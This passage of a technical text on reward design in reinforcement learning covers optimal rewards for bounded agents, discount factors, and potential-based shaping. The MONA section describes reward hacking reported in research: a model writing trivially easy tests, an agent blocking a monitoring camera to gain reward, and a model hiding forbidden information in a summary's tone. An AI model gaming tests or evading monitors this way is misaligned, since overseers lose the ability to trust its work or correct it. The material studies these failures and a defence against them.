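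The agent with this reward took the longer route and earned 0.0895. Sorg then put the same kind of agent in Windy World, where a fan on one square always blows away from the worm, and 95% of the agent's moves from that square fail. In the agent's model, the worm's position has no effect on movement. The agent tried to push through the wind when given the designer's reward, but walked around it when given the optimal reward.

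| Environment | Random actions | Designer's reward | Optimal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden food | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (remembers corridors it has checked) |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best agent that avoids the dark) |
| Windy World | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best agent that avoids the fan) |

In the Dark Room, the agent given the optimal reward performs within 1% of the reference agent, but both stay out of the dark. An agent that could find its way through the dark would probably do better than either, but Sorg did not build one.

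With the reward that Sorg tuned for the Dark Room, the agent earned 0.0782 in Windy World. With the reward tuned for Windy World, it earned 0.0896 in the Dark Room. In both cases it did about as well as it did with the map's own tuned reward. This suggests that the reward matches a weakness of the agent more than a feature of the map, though Sorg calls the result small and preliminary.

In all three environments, the optimal reward adds preferences that the designer doesn't have, such as a preference for novelty or for an accurate model of some part of the map. But none of these rewards reverses the designer's ranking of two outcomes, as the penalty on fish did. In the hidden-food experiment, the agent needs at least 12 steps to eat a worm, eat the next one in another corridor and come back. So the reward for a step with a meal includes a novelty bonus of about 0.9 and totals at least 1.05,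 while the reward for a step without a meal is at most 0.989.

The agent's reward can still reverse the designer's ranking of whole histories, as in the thirst experiment. If the agent finds no worm in a hundred steps but never repeats an action within twenty steps, it earns at least 93. If it eats one worm and then shuttles between two squares for the rest of the hundred steps, it earns about 50. The designer prefers the second run, but the agent's reward ranks the first one higher. These experiments are strong evidence that a bounded agent can need a reward very different from the designer's, but they are no evidence that the reward must reverse the designer's preference between two valued events.

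Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues comes closer to a direct conflict. Acrobot is a standard test problem in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer's reward is −1 for every step this takes. The agent used Q-learning with a coarse table that grouped similar positions. The best reward found was roughly the tip's height minus 0.1, where height ranges from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. It did better than the designer's reward at every table resolution except the coarsest.

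This reward is positive whenever the tip is between 0.1 and the line. If the agent could hold the tip at 0.4 for a hundred steps, it would gain 30 under its own reward and lose 100 under the designer's. The reward presumably works because this agent never learns to hold the tip there. A more capable agent with the same reward might never finish the task.

### An argument from economics

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) prove a similar conclusion in *Information, evolution and utility*, using a model with no learning algorithm. They ask why people enjoy food or sex for their own sake when only descendants count in evolution. Sorg names the paper as an influence, so it isn't a later confirmation of his results, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

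In their model, an individual decides once whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. It then succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The argument has three premises:

- The individual has useful but noisy information about p and q that evolution could not have built in, because conditions change faster than genes do. If p and q never changed, evolution could simply attach a reward to the right act.
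- The individual has to use the same rule to turn every signal into a probability, even though some signals are more reliable than others. Samuelson and Swinkels call this restriction critical. They argue that evolution can easily strengthen a taste for carrots, but can hardly equip a brain with knowledge of vitamin A.
- Evolution can adjust utilities, which play the part of the agent's reward. Success is worth 1, failure 0, and the act of accepting brings an extra y, whatever happens afterwards.

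Let δ be the individual's estimate of p − q, and Δ the true difference. The individual accepts when y + δ > 0. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true difference tends to rise with the estimate, and prove that the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The individual should be indifferent exactly when the two acts are actually equally good on average. If accepting would succeed more often than the other act in the cases where the individual is undecided, raising y increases success, and if it would succeed less often, lowering y does. So y should be zero only if the individual is right on average when it judges the acts equally good.

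The condition concerns close calls, not the average case. Suppose the individual's estimate, δ, is usually around 0.6, and the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. The individual then usually overrates the option, since the true difference averages only 0.4 when δ is 0.6. Yet the best y is 0.2, which pushes the individual further towards accepting. This is because the individual underrates the option in close calls, and those are the only decisions that changing y can affect.

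Samuelson and Swinkels's best-known example is the fear of snakes. Many people stay afraid even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, but few fear mushrooms. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where one trip in 1,000 ends in a fatal bite and the rest pass without any sign of danger. Eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. One mushroom is more dangerous than one trip, but an eater who falls ill learns to stop. Someone who crosses the swamp gets no warning and has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 trips.

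A fear that persists despite reassurance therefore protects people when the reassurance is wrong, though it also keeps them from crossing some harmless swamps. The numbers are invented and Samuelson and Swinkels present the example as a sketch, but it shows why a bad experience can't always replace a built-in fear.

They also consider the case where one reward has to serve many choices. People may judge the dangers of a hunting trip quite well but the risk of a future famine badly, so they need a stronger incentive to eat a steak within reach than to hunt for one. A single utility for steak can't be right for both. Their model solves this by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. In one numerical example, the best incentive to accept is 1/8 for the distant option and 3/8 for the visible one, and a penalty of 1/4 for refusing the visible option makes up the difference. Robson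 and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, later suggested that another such design problem may explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy the results of their choices.

Most of these utilities, like the novelty bonus, add a preference but still rank success above failure. In an extreme case, that ranking no longer always holds. In another of their examples, the individual's information about a visible option is worthless, while accepting succeeds half the time and refusing one time in six, so the individual should always accept, whatever its signals suggest. To ensure this, the utility has to reward accepting itself by at least 1 more than refusing, and 1 is the full value of success. Failure after accepting then ranks at least as high as success after refusing.

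This case resembles that of the wrongly certain agent, but here a reward that keeps the designer's order does almost as well as the best one. If accepting brings only 0.9 more than refusing, every success still ranks above every failure, and the individual accepts in 99.5% of cases. The wrongly certain agent makes the same mistake every time, whereas only some of this individual's signals are misleading enough that it needs the full extra reward for accepting.

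## How does the time horizon decide which outcome should be rewarded?

In Fish-or-Bait, learning to fish was worthwhile only if the run was long enough. A short calculation shows how long a run must be to make learning any slow-to-learn activity worthwhile.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose an easy activity earns the designer b per step almost from the start. A hard activity earns nothing during the N steps it takes to learn, and f per step after that, where f is larger than b. Over a horizon of H steps, the easy activity earns bH and the hard one f(H − N). The hard activity therefore earns more when

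f(H − N) > bH, or H > fN/(f − b)

If the hard activity yields ten times as much per step as the easy one, the horizon has to be only 11% longer than the learning time, N, for the hard activity to be worth learning. The horizon has to be twice the learning time if the hard activity yields twice as much, and eleven times the learning time if it yields 10% more. Horizons between N and fN/(f − b), where f and b are the per-step yields of the hard and easy activities, correspond to the range in which the best reward in Fish-or-Bait penalized fish.

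Sorg doesn't make this calculation for Fish-or-Bait, but his numbers allow a rough estimate. Eating worms earns b = 0.04 per step, learning to fish takes about N = 12,000 steps with the best reward, and the best reward switches from favoring worms to favoring fish at a horizon of 26,000 steps. Over that horizon, eating worms would earn 1,040. To match that in the 14,000 steps left after learning, fishing must earn f = 0.074 per step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. So although the designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm, fishing earns less than twice as much per step.

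The designer's own reward provides another check on this estimate. Under that reward, the switch comes at about 40,000 steps. Eating worms would have earned 1,600 by then, and fishing at 0.074 per step takes about 21,500 steps to earn as much. That leaves about 18,500 steps for learning, 6,500 more than with the optimal reward. At 0.074 per step, those extra steps reduce the designer's reward by about 480, close to the gap of about 450 that Sorg reports. The estimate also implies that the gap grows by f − b, about 0.034 per step, while only one of the two agents fishes.

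The close match is partly luck. The predicted gap is about 410 if learning takes 11,000 steps instead of 12,000, and 560 if it takes 13,000. The calculation also assumes that the agent earns nothing while learning and that both agents fish equally well afterwards. Still, it shows how a better reward can shorten the break-even horizon. With these numbers, each step saved in learning shortens it by f/(f − b), or about 2.2 steps.

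### A limit on the goal or on the world

Suppose a designer runs a fishing robot on a lake until Friday. The designer may be selling the robot that day and not care what it catches for the new owner, or the lake may freeze and leave nothing to catch. Sorg treats these two limits as equivalent, and the optimal reward is the same for both.

This is because only the catch before Friday adds to the designer's return in either case. If the robot can't foresee the sale or the freeze, a given reward makes it act the same way until Friday. Each candidate reward therefore gets the same score whether the robot faces the sale or the freeze, so the same candidate scores highest. Moving either event to Wednesday changes the scores, and a reward that encourages slow learning may no longer score highest.

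The two cases can differ if the robot can plan. With an accurate model of the lake, it would expect the ice but not the sale. It might then give up long projects before the frost without any special reward, but continue them until the sale.

A discount factor can also be read as the probability that a run continues after each step. If a run has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the agent collects a reward t steps ahead with probability 0.99^t, so the expected undiscounted sum equals a discounted sum with γ = 0.99. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly describes a reduced discount factor as containing an implicit absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. The Fish-or-Bait agent learned as if its run would last 100 steps on average, while the designer counted up to 50,000 steps.

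### Four kinds of horizon

Four quantities can limit how much of the future counts. This table also includes Sorg's experiment on planning depth, which is described below.

| | What it sets | Fish-or-Bait | Planning-depth experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation period | Steps whose reward the designer counts | 1,000 to 50,000 | 200,000, standing in for an endless run |
| Training length | Steps the agent can learn from | Same steps | Same steps |
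| Planning depth | Steps the agent looks ahead before acting | No planning | 0 to 9 |
| Discount factor | Weight the agent gives to later rewards | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When an agent's time horizon differs from its designer's, giving it the designer's own reward may lead it to pursue something other than the designer's return. Suppose an agent chooses once between a prize of 1 now and a prize of 3 after 150 steps, and the designer counts both in full. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent values the later prize at 3 × 0.99^150, or about 0.66, and takes the smaller one. Raising the reward for the later prize to 5 corrects this, and the rewards still rank the two prizes as the designer does.

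The designer can also be forced to reverse the ranking when the agent looks further ahead than the designer does. Suppose the designer counts only the first 100 steps, while the agent doesn't discount and doesn't know about the cutoff. The later prize is now worth nothing to the designer, but the agent will take it if it has the higher reward. To make sure the agent takes the early prize, the designer has to give the later one a lower reward, which reverses the ranking of the two events. The new reward still ranks the two histories as the designer does, because the history with the early prize earns 1 within the first 100 steps and the other earns nothing.

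The designer can avoid this reversal if the agent discounts at all. The later prize can keep a slightly higher reward, because the discount over 150 steps will make the early one more attractive.

### How far ahead the agent plans

Sorg tested planning depth in the three-corridor grid from the hidden-food experiment, but this time the agent could always see the worm. The designer's reward was again 1 per worm. Before each action, the agent used its learned model to find the best course of action up to a fixed depth, breaking ties at random.

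The longest trip to a worm takes six moves. The agent then needs one step to eat and another to collect the reward, so with a planning depth of 8 it can always foresee the reward for eating. At depth 3, an agent far from the worm expects zero reward from every action and wanders at random. The alternative rewards combined a reward for eating with the novelty bonus from the hidden-food experiment, which gives even a short-sighted agent a reason to explore.

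For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg picked the best combination using runs of 10,000 steps and then measured its performance over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs. Measuring that combination separately makes it less likely that its lead was due to luck.

At planning depth 0, the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so a better reward can't help. From depth 8 on, the agent already does as well as possible with the designer's reward. The optimal reward helped most at a depth in between, and in some cases it improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues, who first published the experiment, expect the same pattern with other limits on the agent, since a new reward can do little for an agent that is almost helpless or almost perfect.

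The agent has five actions, so a planner that checks every action sequence must check 25 times as many to look two steps further. In a grid this small, a planner can avoid most of that work by storing a value for each state, but this becomes impractical when the number of states is very large.

### The discount factor as a design choice

In the planning-depth experiment, the designer counted all worms equally, but Sorg made the agent discount later ones so that it would pursue food promptly. Without a discount, an agent that plans eight steps ahead and sees a worm nearby is indifferent between eating it now and eating it a few steps later. Because it makes a new plan at every step, it can keep putting off the meal. Even a small discount makes the earlier meal better. Sorg calls this discounting another way of designing the agent's goals, although he doesn't search for the best discount factor.

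Some preferences don't fit any fixed discount factor. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. With γ = 0.9, rewards that give the best behavior its correct value also give staying on the high path a value of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the high path. Pitis proves that the same problem arises with every fixed discount factor below 1.

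An agent that finds the best policy isn't affected, because it heads for the low path. But a bounded agent that could only stay on the high path or the middle one would choose the middle, which is worth 50 less to the designer. Pitis proposes a discount factor that depends on the state and action and can temporarily exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

### When a shorter horizon works better

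Designers often shorten an agent's planning horizon to save computing time. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis, 2015) shows that a shorter horizon can also lead to better decisions if the agent has learned its model from limited data. The paper keeps the designer's reward and changes the discount factor used for planning, whereas Sorg changed the reward and kept the discount factor fixed.

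Suppose an agent chooses once between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, the agent gets 0.1 on every later step forever. If it fails, the agent gets nothing. The true chance of success is 5%, but the agent has seen one success in five trials and believes the chance is 20%. With the designer's discount factor, γ = 0.99, success is worth 0.99 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 9.9. The agent values the gamble at 1.98 and takes it, although its true value is about 0.5. With γ = 0.9, success is worth 0.9, so the agent values the gamble at 0.18 and takes the sure reward. The shorter horizon keeps the agent from acting on a poor estimate of the distant future. If the chance really were 20%, the shorter horizon would make the agent miss a good gamble.

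Jiang and colleagues prove a general bound on this trade-off. Let γ_eval be the designer's discount factor and γ the one the agent plans with. The loss is how much less the agent's policy earns than the best policy, by the designer's measure, in the state where the difference is largest. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R_max · (γ_eval − γ)/[(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n)]

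Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. The part before the plus sign is the loss from giving too little weight to the future, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The part after it is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ is therefore usually between 0 and γ_eval, and it rises as the agent collects data.

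P is the number of policies that could be optimal in some environment with the same states, actions and rewards. At γ = 0, barring ties, P is 1, because only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal. P grows with γ and, in most cases, reaches at least A^(S−2), where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. An agent that chooses among more policies using the same data is more likely to overfit, meaning that it picks a policy that looks good only because of errors in the data.

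The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ_eval is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. But with ten states, two actions, 50 samples of each action in each state and δ = 0.05, the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 7,000.

In an experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and had an agent learn a model of each from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. The designer's discount factor γ was 0.99, but the best one for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65 on average, and it rose with the amount of data. By the usual conversion, 1/(1 − γ), that is a horizon of less than three steps instead of 100.

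Random environments probably favor short horizons. Rewards are available everywhere, and each action can lead to any of five random states, so the effects of a choice soon fade. In Fish-or-Bait, by contrast, an agent that looked only three steps ahead would have no reason to carry a worm to the fish. Jiang, Singh and Tewari later studied which features of the rewards and the environment limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

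A short horizon can also help when the agent has an accurate model but can only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with UCT, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state. On a standard test problem, an intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

A designer can choose the discount factor without knowing the true environment. One way is to learn a model from part of the data, plan with several discount factors, and test the resulting policies on a model learned from the rest. In the random environments, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data. No single discount factor was best for every amount.

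*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a particular penalty to the quantity the learner minimizes. How much this helps depends on the amount of data, which situations the data cover and how quickly the agent moves between them. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), the agent learns where its model is unreliable and uses a shorter planning horizon there. Sorg's Dark Room reward addressed the same weakness by making the agent avoid places where its model is unreliable. *POMRL* (2022) again finds that the best horizon grows as the model improves.

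### Moving foresight from the agent to the designer

A designer may also want a short-sighted agent because the reward used in training is a flawed stand-in for the designer's own. An agent that optimizes over many steps can find elaborate ways to exploit the flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that limits this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the expected rewards that follow. A MONA agent chooses it for

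immediate reward + approval

The overseer gives approval by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer expects them to help.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, because these were easier to pass. Its training reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same reward for each step as ordinary training, but the reward for passing the tests no longer influenced how the model wrote them. The model received less training reward but wrote better code. The researchers had instructed the model to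 act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

Another experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a grid could push two boxes into a hole, but the designer wanted only one pushed in. A camera ended the run when it saw a box fall in. The agent earned 1 per box and lost 0.01 per step. Blocking the camera therefore let it earn more by pushing in the second box, provided this took fewer than 100 extra steps. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in one box, while an agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera and pushed in both. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, at some intermediate horizons it pushed in one box without blocking the camera.

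The approval in this experiment steers the agent away from the run with the highest training reward. It therefore ranks the two runs in the opposite order from the training reward and in the same order as the designer, who prefers the run with one box.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignores everything after that. A discount factor sets a looser limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh earlier ones however late it arrives.

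The protection depends on keeping actual results out of the approval. In a third experiment, a model summarized a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The correct answers in the made-up data depended on nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone, but with MONA it did not. When the researchers based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hints returned because they led to more correct decisions.

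MONA can't stop an agent from exploiting the reward in a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. It will usually miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

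## Can the reward be improved without changing the ranking?

In the planning-depth experiment, a novelty bonus made up for some of the foresight the agent lacked, but it also gave the agent a preference that the designer didn't have. *Potential-based shaping* can help a short-sighted agent without this side effect. It moves reward from later steps to earlier ones without changing the ranking of policies.

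### Bonuses that cancel

Designers have long added small bonuses to guide a learning agent, and the bonuses can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example with a bicycle. The agent loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal, with no discount. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, the agent gains 2 by stepping forward and still loses 1 by stepping back. It can then gain 1 each time it goes forward and back, and repeating this forever is worth more than reaching the goal. In an experiment with a simulated bicycle, the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point.

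The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, did this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. A step from s to s′ then earns the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the potential of a state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the added terms have the discounted sum

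[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a run that never ends, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. The returns of all histories from the same starting state therefore change by the same amount, and so do the expected returns of all policies. The best policies remain the best, and every other policy falls short of them by the same amount as before.

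Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change that is not of this form, other than multiplying the reward by a positive number, can lead to worse policies in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a short proof of a related result: if adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever the original reward, then it preserves the whole ranking of policies. The condition must hold when the original reward is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. All policies must therefore be equally good under F alone, so F adds the same amount to each policy's expected return.

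### Reversed events, unchanged histories

Suppose a run begins with a choice between two events. Event a gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Event b gives 0 and leads to event c, which gives 10 and ends the run. Rewards are not discounted. An agent that plans one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and chooses a, so the designer gets 1 instead of 10.

Now give the state after b a potential of 10 and all other states a potential of zero:

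| Event | Original reward | Potential gained | Potential paid back | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| c | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The one-step planner now chooses b. The original reward ranks c first, a second and b last, and the new one reverses that order. But the history with a still totals 1, and the history with b and c still totals 10, so an agent that could plan the whole run would act the same way under either reward.

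So a reversal between single events can be harmless, and comparing two rewards event by event can't show whether they conflict. The penalty on fish in Fish-or-Bait caused a different kind of reversal, because the gap between a fish run and a worm run changed with every meal. Shaping can change a run's total only by an amount that depends on the run's first and last states.

The best potential for a short-sighted planner is the *optimal value* of each state, the expected return from there under the best policy. In the example, this also gives the starting state a potential of 10. Event a then gives a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while b and c both give 0. Every correct step earns zero and every mistake earns a negative reward equal to the return it loses, so the planner only needs to look one step ahead. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the problem, so in practice the potential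 has to be an estimate. For a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen describes a potential of minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal gets −10, roughly the expected return from there.

Shaping helps the one-step planner because that agent doesn't add up rewards over whole histories. An agent that does gains nothing from shaping, even if its beliefs are wrong, because the potentials cancel along imagined histories as well as real ones. So no potential could have deterred the agent that was wrongly certain of success. The same should hold for the agent in the hidden-food experiment, which planned as far ahead as necessary with a bad model. The novelty bonus helped that agent because, unlike shaping, it changed the total rewards.

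### The last state of a run

If a run stops after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains, and the agent may be able to influence it by choosing where the run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, but the designer has given them potentials of 1,000 and 10. From a neighboring state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

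Grześ's solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero, so that the last step subtracts the potential of the state before it. In the example with a, b and c, c then subtracts the full 10. An earlier suggestion, to leave out the shaping term on the final step, doesn't work because the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the sum.

The rule also covers runs that stop at a step limit. Any state can be the last one in such a run. Its potential must be zero when the run ends there, but it can keep its usual potential when the run continues. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) points out that learning methods usually limit the horizon to save computation, and that this limit biases the result when the designer uses shaping.

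### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For a large class of learners, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward, and the other instead starts with each entry Q(s, a) in its table higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

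The proof shows that if the two tables have changed equally so far, they will change equally at the next update. Each update moves an entry in proportion to its error, which is the reward plus γ times the best entry in the next state, minus the current entry. The shaped agent's reward includes the extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the other agent, the best entry in the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and the current entry is higher by Φ(s), which adds the same amount to the error.

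The tables continue to differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent whose choices depend only on the differences between entries in the same state. Such agents include one that always takes the action with the highest entry, and one that sometimes takes a random action instead, as in Fish-or-Bait. Wiewiora extends the result to several related learning methods. For agents that use a table, he advises designers to set the starting values directly, because this is simpler.

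In the example with a, b and c, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and every entry in the table starts at zero. With shaping, the first time the agent tries b, b's entry rises to 0.1 × 10 = 1. Without shaping, but with c's entry starting at 10 instead of zero, b's entry also rises to 0.1 × (0 + 10) = 1. With neither change, b's entry stays at zero after the first try, while a's rises to 0.1.

Starting values lose their influence as an agent gains experience, so a bad potential does only temporary harm if the agent keeps learning. Suppose the designer was wrong and c gives no reward. In the unshaped agent, c's entry starts at 10 and loses a tenth of its value on each visit. The entry for b climbs to almost 3.9 before falling, and after 35 visits it is below 1, the true value of a. The agent wastes a few dozen tries because of the mistake, but the policy it eventually learns is the same.

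In a short run, though, the temporary effect may last the whole time. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to reach a goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high, the time grows only polynomially, provided that actions have predictable results. The constant added to the designer's reward in Fish-or-Bait is a simple case of shaping in which all states have the same potential.

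In runs of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the penalty on fish kept the agent from learning to fish after a lucky accident. A potential of −100 for standing in the fish corner with a worm might do the same, though Sorg did not test this. By Wiewiora's result, this potential is equivalent to starting all entries for that state at −100. Each try of an action removes only about a tenth of the error, so its entry would still be near −10 after 22 tries. The agent would reach the corner with a worm only by accident, so the low values could easily last for the whole run. If this works, a reward that ranks all policies as the designer does could have achieved the same result without reversing fish and worms.

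### Where shaping falls short for planners

A planner that looks H steps ahead needs a way to evaluate the states where its plans end. Chess programs use a heuristic that scores the final position of each line of play. Sorg proves that planning with a potential-based reward has the same effect. The potential terms sum to γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀) over H steps, so the planner effectively adds a score for the last state it considers. This leftover term causes trouble at the end of a real run, but it helps a planner whose plan stops before the run does.

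This is also the limit of the method. If two plans start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps, shaping changes their totals equally, whatever happens in between. An unrestricted reward can favor one route over the other. If the planner's only fault is that it stops too early, this makes no difference, because a potential equal to the optimal value corrects the fault completely. But planners for large problems make other errors. Sorg studied two such planners:

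- *Sparse Sampling* considers a few random results of each action instead of all of them. Its estimates are noisy, and because it takes the highest estimate at each stage, it tends to pick those that are too high by luck.
- *UCT* chooses badly in its early simulations and then includes them in its averages, so a good action can look bad.

These errors arise throughout the plan, and a score for the final state is poorly placed to correct them.

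Sorg's first test was Marble Maze, a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The designer earns 1 each time the agent reaches the goal, and both the goal and the pits send the agent back to the start. One move in five fails and takes the agent sideways. Each trial used a new random maze, and the agent learned a model of it by counting. Sorg compared potentials, which had one number per square, with an unrestricted reward, which had a separate number for every combination of square, action and next square. He tuned both during the run by adjusting the numbers in small steps to raise the designer's return. He also tested potentials that the agent learned as estimates of value, and potentials equal to the exact optimal values.

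When Sparse Sampling was limited to two samples per action, the unrestricted reward did better than every kind of potential at each planning depth, averaged over 100 trials. With the exact optimal values as potentials, the agent did worse planning three steps ahead than one, because the deeper plan had more room for sampling errors. Sorg then tested UCT with 100 simulated futures per decision in a version of the maze where moves never fail. The unrestricted rewards led to nearly optimal behavior at every depth from 1 to 15. At depth 5, the tuned potentials did better than the exact optimal values, so the best potential also depends on the agent's faults.

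In Sorg's second test, the board game Othello, both kinds of reward used the same 64 weights, one for each square of the board, so the unrestricted reward could no longer do better just by having more numbers to adjust. A position's score was the total weight of the squares with the agent's pieces minus the total weight of those with the opponent's. After each move, the potential-based reward gave the agent the change in this score, while the unrestricted reward gave it the whole score. A piece that stays in a corner for twenty moves therefore counts twenty times under the unrestricted reward but only once under the potential-based one.

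The designer's reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The agent used UCT with 100 simulated futures per move and played 50,000 games against an opponent that used the designer's reward and planned equally far ahead. At a depth of two moves, rewarding the whole score had no advantage. At 16 moves, it did better than all the potential-based rewards. At 32 moves, there was no statistically significant difference between the best rewards of the two kinds, perhaps because 100 simulations are too few for plans that long.

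Sorg also reports that the 16-move agent with the unrestricted reward averaged 0.94 against the two-move opponent, while a two-move agent with a potential learned from a million games of self-play averaged 0.88. These agents differ in planning depth as well as reward, so the gap of 0.06 doesn't measure the benefit of leaving the potential-based class. The opponent was also weak, since it moved at random until the game was two moves from its end.

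The Marble Maze and the 16-move games are therefore the clearest evidence that potential-based rewards can be worse than others for a bounded planner, though Sorg's tuning method may have missed better potentials. He doesn't report whether the rewards that did best reversed the designer's ranking of any histories, so these experiments don't show that a reversal was necessary.

### What each kind of change preserves

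The first three changes in this table keep the ranking of all policies in a given environment. The last is a wider class that protects only the best policies:

| Change to the reward | Single events | Histories from the same start | Policies | Best policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | same order | same order | same order | same |
| Potential-based shaping | can change | same order | same order | same |
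| Redistributing reward among an action's possible results, with the same average | can change | can change | same order | same |
| Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | can change | can change | can change | same |

For shaping, the table assumes either endless runs with a discount or zero potential at the end. Even then, shaping can reorder histories that begin in different states. Suppose a robot starts by chance in the kitchen, with a potential of 5, or in the hall, with a potential of zero. Shaping subtracts the starting potential, so a run from the kitchen that was worth 6 is now worth 1 and ranks below a run from the hall worth 3. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so this reversal doesn't change which policy is better. If all starting states have the same potential, a case Skalse and colleagues treat separately, shaping also preserves the order of histories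 from different starts.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to construct any reward in the widest class. The designer chooses a new value ψ(s) for every state, with complete freedom, and then sets the new rewards R₂ so that

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

The two sides must be equal for the actions that were best under the old reward and unequal for all others. If ψ is zero everywhere, the best actions earn zero on average and the others can earn any negative amount. Suppose one mistake is worth −1 to the designer and another is worth −50. The new reward may give the first −50 and the second −1, so an agent that sometimes misses the best action will tend to make the mistake that is worse for the designer.

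To use this freedom, the designer has to know which action is best in every state, and would then have little need for a learning agent. Shaping doesn't require this knowledge, because any guess at the potentials leaves the best policy in the long run unchanged, and a good guess speeds up learning.

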